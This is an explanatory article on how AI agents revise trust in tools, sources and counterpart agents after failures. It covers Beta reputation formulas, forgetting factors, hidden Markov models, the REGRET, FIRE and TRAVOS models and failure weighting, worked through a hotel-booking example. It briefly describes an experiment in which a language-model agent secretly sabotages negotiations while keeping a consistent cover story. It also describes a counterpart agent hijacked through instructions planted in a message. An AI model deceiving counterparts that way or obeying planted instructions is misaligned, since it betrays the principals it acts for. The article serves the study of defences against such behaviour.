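# How AI agents should revise trust in counterparts and sources after violations and repair

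## What do trust, violation and repair mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone by taking actions such as running searches, sending messages, spending money and editing files. Most current agents run on a large language model, and most also call other programs, read what strangers have published and, increasingly, deal with agents that act for somebody else. Their results therefore depend on parties they do not control, and sooner or later one of those parties fails. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have studied how far an agent should rely on each party and how that should change after a failure. They call this field computational trust and took its vocabulary largely from philosophy, sociology and game theory.

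### A booking agent and the parties it depends on

For example, an agent might book business trips for a small firm. The firm is its *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for and takes instructions from. To arrange three nights in Lisbon, the agent queries a fare-search program, which is a *tool*, a program or service that an agent calls to get a result or carry out an action. It also reads a review site, which is a *source*, meaning anything whose statements the agent may believe, and negotiates with the hotel's own agent, which is a *counterpart*, another agent it has to deal with.

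The booking agent needs to estimate how likely each of these parties is to perform as expected in a given kind of task. That estimate is the party's *trust level*, and it can differ from one kind of task to another. In *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, the doctoral thesis on which much of the field builds, Marsh (1994) remarks that he would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane. Similarly, the hotel's agent may be reliable about room rates but not about airport transfers. A party's *reputation* is an estimate of its trustworthiness based on others' reports, such as the hotel's 4.3 stars on the review site.

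A *permission* lets a party do or see something, such as charge the firm's card or read the traveller's passport number. *Exposure* is the most that the agent or its principal can lose if the party betrays it now. If the firm prepays three nights at €140, its exposure is at least €420, plus any harm a thief could do with the passport number. If the traveller pays on leaving, the exposure is closer to the cost of finding another room late at night. Exposure can fall while the trust level stays the same. For example, paying on departure reduces what the firm can lose without making the hotel any more honest.

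Suppose the hotel's agent confirms €140 a night with breakfast, but the hotel charges the traveller €190 a night and provides no breakfast. This is a *violation*, a failure to perform as expected, whatever the reason. *Repair* is anything the hotel's side does afterwards to regain trust, such as apologising, explaining, refunding the €150, fixing its booking system, or simply honouring the next ten bookings.

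### Trust, trustworthiness and the decision to rely

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* opens by distinguishing trust, an attitude of the party that trusts, from trustworthiness, a property of the other party. An agent can easily have little trust in a scrupulous hotel after one garbled booking, or trust a swindler highly for months. A rule for revising trust changes only the agent's attitude, and a good rule keeps that attitude close to the counterpart's actual trustworthiness.

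According to the same entry, trusting someone requires being vulnerable to them and relying on their competence and willingness. Most philosophers add that trust is more than reliance. An alarm clock that breaks disappoints its owner but does not betray him, so on this usage the booking agent only relies on its fare tool. Computer scientists have been less strict. Marsh applies trust to inanimate things too. Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, define it as a belief that the other party will do what it says or will reciprocate, "given an opportunity to defect to get higher payoffs". A fare tool has no payoffs, though the company that runs it may well earn a commission on some fares. The broad usage is the practical one for an agent, which has to decide whether to act on a quoted fare whether or not the tool can betray it.

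Estimating trust and deciding whether to act on it are separate steps. Marsh scores trust from −1 up to, but not including, +1. He excludes +1 because it would mean blind trust, which involves no consideration. Zero means the agent has no view either way, perhaps because it has never met the other party. A negative score means distrust, and complete distrust normally requires evidence. The agent cooperates only if its trust in a given situation exceeds a "cooperation threshold", which rises with the perceived risk and the importance of the matter and falls with the other party's perceived competence. The same trust level can therefore justify a €20 deposit but rule out a €420 prepayment.

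Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011), in *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems*, include the decision in their definition of trust, so a model that only produces scores is not a trust model. In their example, one partner has a score of 0.6 that is fully reliable as a measurement and another has a score of 0.8 whose reliability is only 0.4, and the numbers alone don't determine which partner to choose.

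An experiment with language models suggests that this distinction matters in practice. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate over 20 games in a row while one secretly tried to prevent any deal. After each game, the agents scored one another. In the main setting, by the fifth game, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5 to 100% of assessments. Yet agents that only saw their own scores did not reach significantly more agreements than agents with no scores. Adding instructions on how to use the scores when proposing and voting raised agreement for at least one model. In the second setting, which had fewer hard bargainers, Grok 4.1 Fast's agreement rate rose from 45.5% without scores to 68.5% with scores and instructions.

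When the researchers gave agents with the instructions the scores that Grok had formed without instructions, agreement in that setting still rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, so better scores do not explain the gain. The instructions alone were not enough, because agreement mostly fell when every score was fixed at 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged its counterparts more accurately than Grok but gained much less from its scores, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

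### Four causes of one failure

The booking agent sees a bill for €190 where it expected €140. At least four different histories fit that observation.

The hotel's agent may have made a chance error, since language models do not give the same output every time. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, describe a request for conference flights that produces a sensible itinerary one time and, the next time, a return flight on the morning of the last day because it was on sale. The hotel's agent could have dropped the breakfast and the agreed rate in the same way. If so, the booking agent should get the bill corrected and lower the trust level only a little, because a hotel that makes one mistake in 200 bookings is still a good hotel.

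The hotel's agent may instead be unable to quote accurate rates. Perhaps it has no access to live rates and quotes last month's, so it will be wrong again whenever rates have changed, even if its owner is honest. It then makes sense to get rates from the front desk but keep using the hotel's agent for late check-ins. Connecting the agent to live rates would do far more to restore trust in its quotes than an apology would.

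Bad faith is a third possibility. The owner may have set the agent up to quote low and bill high, like the ticket sellers in Dignum and Dignum's example, whose suspiciously low prices hide extra costs or a plan never to deliver. Such a motive carries over to other tasks, so trust should fall on every task. Good conduct on small bookings is also weaker evidence of good faith than it would otherwise be, because a cheat gives up little by behaving well on them.

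Finally, an attacker may have taken over the hotel's agent, for instance by planting instructions in a message the agent read. Dignum and Dignum list such malicious inputs among the security problems of current agents. The record of 200 good bookings then doesn't describe whoever is now sending the messages. The booking agent should withdraw access to the card and the passport number at once and warn the hotel by telephone. Once the hotel regains control of its agent, the old record may well count again.

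Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone's model of trust, which Pinyol and Sabater-Mir summarise, helps to distinguish these cases. The model centres on two beliefs, that the other party can do the task and that it will do it. Lack of ability undermines the first belief, and bad faith undermines the second. Chance error barely weakens either, and after a takeover both beliefs are still about the original party rather than the one now in control.

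In practice the agent will often be unable to tell which case it faces. The honest negotiators in Sarker and colleagues' games had no direct way to distinguish sabotage from hard bargaining, and the saboteur had instructions to keep its public explanations consistent with its cover. A cheating hotel would presumably blame a clerical slip. Mistaking a takeover for a slip can expose the firm's card details, which is worse than the phone call and delay caused by the opposite mistake. The agent therefore has reason to suspend permissions before it knows the cause, and to settle the longer-term trust level as evidence comes in. Billing errors that always favour the hotel, for example, are less likely to be accidental than errors that sometimes favour the guest.

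### Lowering, holding and rebuilding

After a violation, the agent has to decide how far to lower its trust, how long to keep it low, and what should raise it again. A rule that works well for one of these decisions can work badly for another.

Marsh ties the size of a drop in trust to how much damage the failure does, and has trust fall especially sharply when a party defects on an agent that had earlier helped it. His account also shows why keeping trust low is itself risky. Once two agents trust each other too little to cooperate, each refusal confirms the other's low opinion. They can start cooperating again only if one of them takes a chance on the other, which becomes harder to justify the further trust has fallen. For example, a booking agent that drops the Lisbon hotel for good will never find out that the hotel has replaced its faulty system.

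*Probation*, a period in which the agent uses a party again only for small or closely checked tasks, lets the agent gather new evidence at low risk. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on trust, the more one monitors and constrains somebody, the less one trusts them. If a hotel bills correctly while the agent checks every line, the agent learns that the hotel can bill correctly, but learns less about what it would do unchecked.

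### First-hand experience and witnesses

Evidence for any of this comes from the agent's own dealings or from other people's. First-hand experience is hard to fake but scarce, since the firm may send someone to Lisbon only twice a year. Witness reports, like those on the review site, are plentiful, but the witnesses may have other standards, be mistaken or lie. In a 2005 review of the field, Jordi Sabater and Carles Sierra distinguished models that assume witnesses are honest, models that allow for witnesses who hide or bias information without lying, and models that allow for witnesses who lie.

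Marsh proposes a cautious limit for second-hand trust: an agent that hears about a stranger from a witness should trust the stranger no more than the witness does, and no more than it trusts the witness. The review site thus calls for two judgements, one about the hotel's reputation and one about the site that reports it. (One person may also be behind many of the reviews, a problem with a literature of its own.)

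An agent can rely partly on rules that bind everyone, rather than only on its own judgement. Ramchurn and colleagues call this system-level trust, as distinct from the individual-level trust that one agent has in another. An escrow service that releases the money only after check-out would be an example. Security measures help less, because, as Pinyol and Sabater-Mir observe, cryptographic safeguards can establish who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but not whether its content is any good. For example, an authentic booking confirmation can still be for a room that does not exist.

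### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Many experiments on trust use a single game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. Say that the hotel cooperates by holding the room at the agreed rate, and the booking agent cooperates by not cancelling at the last minute. The usual payoffs are these, with the booking agent's score first:

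| | Hotel cooperates | Hotel defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Booking agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Booking agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than cooperating, because it averages 2.5 per round.

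When the game is repeated, a player can use its current move to reward or punish earlier ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which strategies met for 200 rounds. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against a player that always defects, tit-for-tat loses by 9 points to 14, and the whole gap comes from the first round. Two tit-for-tat players score 30 each. From such results, Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton argued in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) that reciprocity can get started in an asocial world, do well among many other strategies, and resist invasion once established. But tit-for-tat handles accidents badly. If one of two such players defects once by mistake, they take turns punishing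 each other and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until something breaks the cycle.

Every defection in the game is a choice, so the game cannot represent violations caused by lack of ability or by takeover of the agent. Chance errors occur only if the experimenter adds them. Ramchurn and colleagues point out that real conduct varies by degree, so a slightly late delivery is poor cooperation rather than betrayal. Marsh used the game himself but thought it inherently confrontational, with no real communication between the players, so nobody can apologise in the basic version.

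### From Marsh to language-model agents

When Marsh wrote his thesis, designers of multi-agent systems assumed that the agents would be trustworthy. He argued that this assumption worked in the laboratory but would fail outside it, where some agents would be malicious. He expressed trust as formulas that a program could run, and tested them on simple agents that moved about and played the Prisoner's Dilemma.

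Other models followed. *Σ-Mem* (2026) traces this line of work through REGRET (2001), which included the social side of reputation; FIRE (2004), which combined several kinds of evidence, including certified references; and TRAVOS (2006), which estimated probabilities from track records. Sabater and Sierra's 2005 review organized the early models. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir's review (online 2011, print 2013) examined whether each model specified how an agent should use the score it produced. Of the 18 models compared on this point, 11 did, 2 did in part, and 5 only produced a score.

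The first agents built on language models used little of this work. Dignum and Dignum reported in 2025 that most such systems treated interactions as stateless, meaning they kept no record of a partner's past behavior. The same hotel could overcharge such a booking agent every month. Researchers have since begun to add such records. *Σ-Mem* keeps a running memory of each agent's reliability. One of the methods that Sarker and colleagues tested revives an older reputation model, in which the language model only counts a counterpart's good and bad acts and a fixed rule turns the counts into a trust level. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the negotiators' agreement rates or gains under this method did not differ significantly from those under methods that left the scoring to the language model.

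## How is a track record turned into a level of trust?

The simplest useful record of a counterpart counts how often it performed as expected and how often it did not. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, used standard statistics to turn those counts into a trust level. Online auctions, file-sharing networks and multiplayer games have since used variants of their method. The method assumes that the counterpart never changes and that witnesses tell the truth, and much of the later work tries to fix one of these two weaknesses.

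### Counting successes and failures

Suppose the Lisbon hotel's agent gets each booking right with some fixed probability p, which the booking agent does not know. Before the first booking, the booking agent treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. For a given p, the chance of a particular sequence with r successes and s failures is p^r × (1 − p)^s. Bayes' rule tells the agent to multiply its prior by that chance. Since the prior is flat, the result has the shape of p^r × (1 − p)^s, rescaled so that the total probability is 1. This is the beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, and its mean serves as the trust level:

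trust level = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 work like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. An unknown hotel therefore starts at 1/2, and one good booking raises it to 2/3 rather than to certainty.

After 20 good bookings and no bad ones, the hotel's trust level is 21/22, or about 0.955. The €190 bill lowers it to 21/23, about 0.913. The next good booking raises it only to 22/24, about 0.917. The hotel needs 21 good bookings in a row to return to about 0.955 (42/44), which would take more than ten years with a firm that visits Lisbon twice a year. In general, one failure after n straight successes takes n + 1 further successes to undo.

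The formula gives failures no extra weight, yet the failure lowered the score by 0.042, while a 21st success would have raised it by 0.002. This is because an average close to 1 can fall much further than it can rise. The drop is smaller when the record is longer. After 200 good bookings, one failure lowers the score by only 0.005, although it takes 201 more good bookings to fully reverse it.

The counts of successes and failures need not be whole numbers. Jøsang and Ismail let a rater split one transaction between the two, so a booking at the right rate but without the promised breakfast might count as half a success and half a failure. They also suggest giving expensive transactions more weight, so that many trivial deals don't dominate the score.

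### How much evidence stands behind the number

A hotel with 2 good bookings and no bad ones can have the same trust level, 0.75, as a hotel with 74 good and 24 bad. The first hotel might be excellent or mediocre, while the second almost certainly gets about three bookings in four right. One more failure would lower the first hotel's trust level to 0.6 but the second's only to 0.743.

A trust level therefore needs a measure of confidence beside it. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) defines confidence as the probability that the true p lies within a chosen margin of the trust level. With a margin of 0.1, confidence is about 0.34 for the hotel with two bookings and about 0.98 for the hotel with 98. An agent that sees only a trust level of 0.75 for both hotels cannot tell that a cheap trial booking would teach it a lot about the first and almost nothing about the second.

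### Forgetting old evidence

All of this assumes that p stays fixed, but p can change when a hotel changes owners, staff or software. Jøsang and Ismail address this with a *forgetting factor*, a number between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies both counts by this factor before adding each new result. With a factor of 0.9, the latest booking has weight 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. However long the record, the weights never add up to more than 1 / (1 − factor), which is 10 in this case, so the agent has an effective memory of 10 interactions. In a long record, bookings more than ten back still supply about a third of the total weight.

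Capping the evidence also limits how high trust can go and how confident the agent can be in it. With a factor of 0.9, even a hotel with 10,000 perfect bookings never scores above 11/12, or about 0.917, and the agent can be no more confident in that score than it would be after ten bookings. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) works through a more extreme case with a factor of 0.5. After five successes and then one failure, the plain formula gives 0.75, while the version that discounts older evidence gives just below 0.5, because the five successes together now count for slightly less than the one failure.

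Jøsang and Ismail illustrate the effect with 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones. The table applies their formula to the same 25 good ratings to show how a single failure changes the score and how long a real decline takes to appear in it.

| Forgetting factor | Effective memory | After 25 successes | After one failure | After five more successes | Straight failures, after the 25 successes, until trust is below 0.5 |
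|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | unlimited | 0.963 | 0.929 | 0.939 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.911 | 0.824 | 0.863 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.812 | 0.625 | 0.781 | 2 |

If a previously honest hotel started overcharging, an agent with a long memory would be overcharged 26 times before it rated the hotel below one it had never dealt with. An agent with a forgetting factor of 0.7 needs only two bad bookings. However, after any number of failures, two good bookings bring its rating of the hotel back above 0.5. It also sharply lowers a good hotel's rating after one bad booking. Because the same forgetting factor controls how fast the agent responds to both good and bad bookings, making it quicker to detect a decline also makes it quicker to forgive.

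Choosing the forgetting factor is hard. Sonja Buchegger and Jean-Yves Le Boudec proposed 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of interactions over which behaviour stays steady. ElSalamouny and colleagues object that the agent must then guess m. They also worked out when forgetting helps, using a simulated party that moved between four states in which it succeeded 100%, 70%, 30% or 0% of the time. Forgetting helped only when the party changed state occasionally. If the party never changed state, it was best to forget nothing. The same was true if it changed state at most steps, because its latest behaviour was then a poor guide to its next move and the long-run average was a better one.

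### Asking whether the party has changed

Forgetting discards old evidence at a constant rate, even if nothing has happened. The alternative is to keep all the evidence and check whether it still describes the same party.

Statisticians call one version of this change-point detection. For the hotel with 20 good bookings, the agent can compare the account that one unknown p governs the whole record with the account that a new unknown p took over after booking 20. If both accounts start from uniform priors, one failure is 11 times as probable under the second account as under the first. The ratio rises to 84 after two failures in a row and about 506 after three. If the agent had put the chance of a change at that point at 1 in 200, the probability that the hotel has changed is about 5% after one failure, 30% after two and 72% after three. The agent can therefore treat one bad bill as bad luck,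 then drop the 20 good bookings from its estimate after the third. A real detector has to apply the same logic to every possible change point.

A hidden Markov model assumes that the party moves back and forth between a few states, each with its own success rate. The agent sees only the outcomes and infers the state from them. *HMM-based Trust Model* (ElSalamouny, Sassone and Nielsen) gives an example with two states. The party succeeds 95% of the time in the good state and 5% of the time in the bad state. At each step, it has a 10% chance of moving to the bad state if it is in the good one, and a 12% chance of moving back if it is in the bad one.

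Bayes' rule then gives the trust level at each step. After a long run of successes, the predicted chance of another is about 0.86. One failure cuts it to 0.38, because failures are so rare in the good state that the party has probably left it. A second failure cuts it to 0.18. If a success follows the first failure instead, the prediction rises back to 0.80. Under the plain Beta formula, by contrast, one failure after 20 successes barely lowers the prediction, but it takes 21 more successes to undo. Neither pattern is right for every party. The prediction recovers quickly here because the model assumes that bad spells last about eight interactions on average and that good results are rare during them. A cheat that behaved well on every other booking would break that assumption, and the model would need a third state to represent it.

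ElSalamouny and colleagues compared the two approaches by simulating the same kind of four-state party and fitting a two-state hidden Markov model to records of 300 interactions. When the party changed state often, the hidden Markov model predicted better than the Beta formula with any forgetting factor. When the party was stable, the model still predicted better than the formula with most forgetting factors, but the formula with a well-chosen factor did slightly better. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to find that factor from the observations alone.

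The hidden Markov model needs a lot of data, and the standard fitting procedure can settle on a set of states that is only locally optimal. At two business trips to Lisbon a year, an agent would take 150 years to collect 300 interactions with a hotel there, so the model is much better suited to a fare-search tool that the agent calls hundreds of times a day. The designer also doesn't have to specify a fixed set of states. *A Probabilistic Model for Trust and Reputation* (Vogiatzis, MacGillivray and Chli, 2010) uses the success probability itself as the hidden state.

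### Adding what others report

An agent that makes only two bookings a year can learn faster by using other people's reports. The simplest method is to add everyone's counts of good and bad stays. If the booking agent has seen 2 good stays and no bad ones, and two other firms report a total of 30 good and 3 bad, it uses 32 and 3. The sum is exactly as good as first-hand evidence if the other firms report truthfully, judge stays by the same standard as the agent, and get the same treatment from the hotel. Jøsang and Ismail relax the first condition by discounting each report according to the reputation of its source.

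REGRET, FIRE and TRAVOS handle the mixture more carefully. In Sabater and Sierra's *REGRET*, the agent rates each aspect of a deal from −1 to +1 and averages the ratings, giving recent ones more weight. It can then combine these averages into a broader score, such as a "good seller" score based 60% on product quality, 20% on price and 20% on delivery date. If the counterpart is a hotel in a chain, the result draws on four kinds of experience, namely the agent's own dealings with the hotel and with others in the chain, and its colleagues' dealings with the hotel and with the chain. The designer sets how much each kind counts.

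A violation in REGRET lowers the average rating and makes the ratings more scattered, which lowers the score's stated reliability. An overcharge in Lisbon can also reduce what the agent expects from the same chain's hotel in Porto. Later good ratings raise the score again. If the agent uses a window that counts only recent ratings, the score also recovers as the bad ratings drop out of it. Sabater and Sierra's first experiment used a window of the latest 20 time steps, with one rating per step. When a seller that had dealt honestly 66 times began to cheat, its score fell quickly, whereas the plain average that Amazon Auctions used responded slowly. But the same window would remove a fraud from the score entirely after 20 later ratings.

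*An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) presents FIRE, which adopts REGRET's treatment of direct experience but measures a rating's age by the time since the agent recorded it. Older ratings count for less, and a designer can specify, for example, that a rating loses half its weight every six months. FIRE combines the resulting score with three others, based on witness reports, rules about roles (such as "expect total honesty from a team-mate") and references that the rated party supplies. It weights each score by its reliability and by an importance that the user sets. A party will present only its best references, so they overstate its quality, but they are available when nothing else is. In a simulated market with 100 providers and 500 consumers, agents relying on references did better after five interactions than agents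 relying on direct experience did after more than 100.

In FIRE, time without new ratings makes a direct-experience score less reliable but leaves the score itself unchanged. Suppose a good stay at a hotel a year ago scored +1 and an overcharge six months ago scored −1. With weights of 0.25 and 0.5, the score is −0.33. If the firm doesn't return for another six months, both weights halve and the score is still −0.33, but its lower reliability shifts weight to witnesses, roles and references, which may be more favourable. New good stays raise the score directly and quickly, because the most recent ratings have the most weight. If the agent instead shrank the Beta counts as time passed, the score of a hotel with a poor record would drift up towards 0.5 and that of an excellent hotel would drift down towards it.

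In *FIRE*, Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2004) tested an earlier version of the model and found that agents using it gained about 40% more from their dealings than agents using Sporas, a centralised reputation model that treats everyone's ratings alike. However, all the simulated agents reported honestly, which both versions of FIRE assume.

Only TRAVOS drops that assumption. The agent starts with the Beta formula on its own experience and consults witnesses only if its confidence is below a set minimum. One violation can trigger this. With a margin of 0.1, the failure after 20 good bookings lowers confidence from about 0.96 to 0.94. If the minimum is 0.95, the agent now consults witnesses, and it would need three more good bookings before it could stop.

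In TRAVOS, an agent checks how similar reports from the same witness have turned out before it uses a new one. If a witness reports 16 good stays and 4 bad ones, the Beta formula converts the report to 0.77. With five brackets, this report falls in the one between 0.6 and 0.8. The agent looks up every earlier time this witness gave a report in that bracket and the agent then dealt with the party itself. It builds a new beta distribution from those outcomes, and the share of that distribution inside the bracket is the witness's estimated accuracy. The lower the accuracy, the closer the agent moves the report towards the uniform prior, which carries no information.

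If 15 of 20 such dealings went well, the accuracy is about 0.67, and the 20 reported stays count as much as about 6 of the agent's own. If only 3 of 10 went well, the accuracy is about 0.03, and the whole report counts as much as about an eighth of one stay. Large counts shrink the most, which also stops a liar from dominating the total by claiming thousands of good stays.

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS on 101 simulated providers with 20 witnesses. When half the witnesses lied as misleadingly as they could, consumers using TRAVOS still estimated the providers more accurately than if they had assumed 0.5 for everyone. When all 20 lied, their estimates were worse than that baseline, but better than those from a version of the Beta system that throws out unusual opinions. Consumers also needed time to learn whom to believe. When half the witnesses lied and consumers had only ten past dealings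 to judge each one by, adding witness reports sometimes made estimates worse than first-hand experience alone. This problem disappeared with 20 past dealings. Other defences are needed against witnesses who build up an accurate record in order to lie later, and against one person posing as many witnesses.

The trust level recovers in TRAVOS as it does in the plain Beta formula, because TRAVOS gives old evidence full weight and treats behaviour as fixed. Trust can also recover without any new conduct by the hotel, if accurate witnesses supply a large number of favourable reports that dilute the agent's own bad experience. This is sensible if the overcharge was a fluke, but it is a mistake if the hotel overcharges only small firms and the witnesses work for large ones, at least until enough of their reports have proved wrong for the agent to discount them.

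### What the score leaves out

All of these models record a failure as a count or a rating, without its cause. The €190 bill adds 1 to the failure count whether it came from a chance error, a lack of ability, bad faith or a takeover. For a hotel with 200 good bookings, the resulting 0.005 drop in trust is fair after a chance error but far too small after a takeover.

Hidden Markov models come closest to diagnosing a failure, since they separate an unlucky result from a change of state. But the bad state in the two-state example is defined only as failing 95% of the time, which would fit a broken rate feed as well as a fraud. *Modeling Context Aware Dynamic Trust Using Hidden Markov Model* (2012) criticises most models of this type for looking only at past outcomes and ignoring the circumstances of each interaction, which can reveal intent. TRAVOS similarly doesn't identify why a witness's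 reports were inaccurate. A low accuracy score can mean that the witness lies, or that the hotel treats the witness better than it treats the agent.

Rating each aspect of a counterpart's behavior separately, as in REGRET and FIRE, narrows the possible causes of a failure a little. If the hotel's scores for room quality and check-in hold steady while its score for billing collapses, a general loss of competence is unlikely. To narrow the causes further, the agent also needs a record of what the hotel promised, what it charged, who gained from the difference, and whether the messages before the failure resembled earlier ones.

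## Should one failure count for more than one success?

The plain Beta formula adds one to its count of successes or failures after each booking. Many designers of newer models think a failure should weigh more than a success, so that trust falls faster than it rises. The two main arguments for this *asymmetric updating* are that an agent learns more from a failure and that a failure does it more harm. Both are often true, but how much the agent learns should affect what it believes about a party, and the harm should affect how much it risks on that belief. A model that mixes the two can make an agent far more suspicious than its designer intended.

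### How much an agent learns from a failure

Suppose every hotel agent is either good and gets 1% of bookings wrong, or bad and gets 30% wrong. The booking agent thinks the Lisbon hotel's agent is good with probability 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. After each booking, it should apply Bayes' rule by multiplying those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that outcome with a good agent divided by its probability with a bad one.

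Suppose a good agent fails on 1% of bookings, a bad one fails on 30%, and the probability that an agent is good starts at 0.9. One failure multiplies the odds that the agent is bad by 30 (0.30/0.01), which lowers the probability that it is good to about 0.23. One success multiplies the odds that it is good by only 1.41 (0.99/0.70), so it takes ten successes in a row to bring the probability back to just above 0.9. The trust level is the chance that the next booking goes right, averaged over the two kinds of agent, and the failure lowers it from 0.96 to 0.77.

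This rule is not biased toward pessimism, because the agent's belief stays the same on average. Before the next booking, the agent expects a failure with probability 0.039, which would lower the probability of "good" by 0.669, and a success with probability 0.961, which would raise it by 0.027. Weighted by their probabilities, the fall and the rise are both 0.026, so they cancel out.

A failure matters much less if good agents fail 5% of the time and bad ones 10%. It then only doubles the odds that the agent is bad, and the trust level falls only from 0.945 to 0.941. Undoing that drop takes 13 successes, because each success raises the odds that the agent is good by just 6%. So the size of the drop depends on how much rarer failures are among good agents than among bad ones, and recovery is slow because failures are uncommon among both.

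In *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, Pant and Yu (2025) argue that failures need a special penalty because "standard Bayesian models assume symmetric updating". The counts in the Beta formula do update symmetrically, but after a good record, a failure already lowers the resulting trust level more than a success raises it.

The Bayesian argument is weak because somebody has to supply the failure rates. If good hotels actually get 5% of bookings wrong rather than 1%, one failure should lower the probability of "good" from 0.9 to 0.6, not to 0.23. The rates also differ by type of failure. Good hotels often answer messages late, so a late answer is weak evidence that a hotel is bad. Charging a guest's card for somebody else's stay is stronger evidence, because good hotels almost never do it.

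The asymmetry reverses when success is rare and hard to fake. Suppose hotels in Lisbon are nearly sold out for a conference. Agents with good contacts find a room 20% of the time, and agents without them 1% of the time. One success multiplies the odds that an agent has good contacts by 20, while one failure divides them by only 1.24, so it takes about 14 failures to cancel a success. This holds only if the agent judging them checks that the room exists. If agents without contacts can also produce a convincing fake confirmation 14% of the time, the factor for an unchecked success falls from 20 to 1.33.

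### What the agent stands to lose

In the early 1980s, the sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, compared placing trust to placing a bet. Only three things matter to somebody who is neutral about risk: the chance P that the other party proves trustworthy, the loss L if it does not, and the gain G if it does. The bet is worth taking if P/(1 − P) is greater than L/G, which amounts to this:

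rely if P > L / (L + G)

In one of Coleman's examples, a manager at the merchant bank Hambros commits £200,000 over the telephone so that a shipyard will release a client's ship before the weekend. If the client's future business is worth £10,000 to the bank, the manager needs to be more than 95% confident of repayment. In another, a farmer bales a stranger's hay before the rain comes and asks only for the cost of the gasoline. He risks an afternoon's work in the hope of a similar favour later, so he only needs to be more than 50% confident that the stranger will return the favour. He also operates the baler himself, which reduces the risk of damage to it.

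If the hotel offers the booking agent €42 off for prepaying €420, the agent should accept only when the chance of getting the room is above 420/462, or about 0.91. If the hotel wanted only a €20 deposit for the same discount, the threshold would be about 0.32. This threshold has the same role as Marsh's cooperation threshold.

A large possible loss is therefore a reason to demand more evidence, but it is not itself evidence that the hotel is unreliable. A big payment may well tempt a dishonest hotel more than a small payment would. If so, the agent should use a lower P for big payments, because its forecast of the hotel's behaviour has changed.

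### What a failure weight does to the score

Several recent systems weight failures more heavily than successes when they calculate a trust score. In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) keep running counts of each agent's successes and failures, with a forgetting factor that discounts older outcomes. Each success adds 1 to the success count, and each failure adds a weight w to the failure count. The score is the success count divided by the sum of the two counts. They describe setting w above 1 as standard where safety is critical, and they use 3 in their simulation.

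If a party succeeds with a fixed probability p, its success count averages p/(1 − forgetting factor) in the long run and its failure count averages w(1 − p)/(1 − forgetting factor). The forgetting factor cancels, so the score settles around

p / (p + w(1 − p))

When w is 3, a party that is 90% reliable therefore scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. In Nipu and colleagues' simulation, scores settled within 0.007 of the formula's value on average.

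Giving failures more weight also slows recovery. With a forgetting factor of 0.9 and a long clean record, the success count levels off at 10 and the failure count is 0. The score is then 1, because this version leaves out the Beta formula's imaginary failure. One failure changes the counts to 9 and w, and after k more successes they are 10 − 0.9^k and w × 0.9^k. The score is back to 0.95 after 7 successes if w is 1, and after 17 if w is 3. At two trips to Lisbon a year, that takes three and a half years if w is 1 and eight and a half if w is 3.

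| Failure weight | Long-run score if 99% reliable | If 90% reliable | If 30% reliable | Score after one failure on a clean record | Successes needed to return to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 17 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 28 |

In the table, when reliability falls from 90% to 30%, the score falls by 0.60 without the weight and by about 0.62 with a weight of 3. This small difference suggests that the weight does not amplify a collapse in reliability into a sharp drop in trust, contrary to what Nipu and colleagues say.

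The weight mainly raises the threshold for trust. Apart from any starting counts, counting each failure w times divides the odds implied by the score by w. Requiring the weighted score to exceed a threshold is therefore the same as requiring unweighted odds w times as high. If the threshold is L/(L + G), the agent behaves as if the possible loss were w times its real size.

An agent that gives failures extra weight can count one loss twice. In the prepayment example, the unweighted rule accepts any hotel that is more than 91% reliable. With a weight of 3 on failures, the same threshold excludes every hotel below about 97%. The agent therefore refuses to prepay a 95% reliable hotel, even though doing so would gain the firm €18.90 on average (0.95 × €42 − 0.05 × €420). If the designer chose the weight because failures are expensive, the €420 loss is counted in both the threshold and the score.

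A designer can avoid this by setting the threshold with the weight in mind, for instance by requiring a score of 0.75 where 90% reliability is enough. But an unweighted score with a threshold of 0.9 would have given the same decisions. The issue matters in practice for Nipu and colleagues' system, which grants permissions by comparing combined scores with thresholds the deployer sets.

### The case for a deliberate bias

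A designer might still want to give failures extra weight. Thresholds depend on guesses about losses, and some losses, such as a leaked passport number, are irreversible and hard to quantify. If the guesses are too low, the extra weight adds a margin of safety to every decision.

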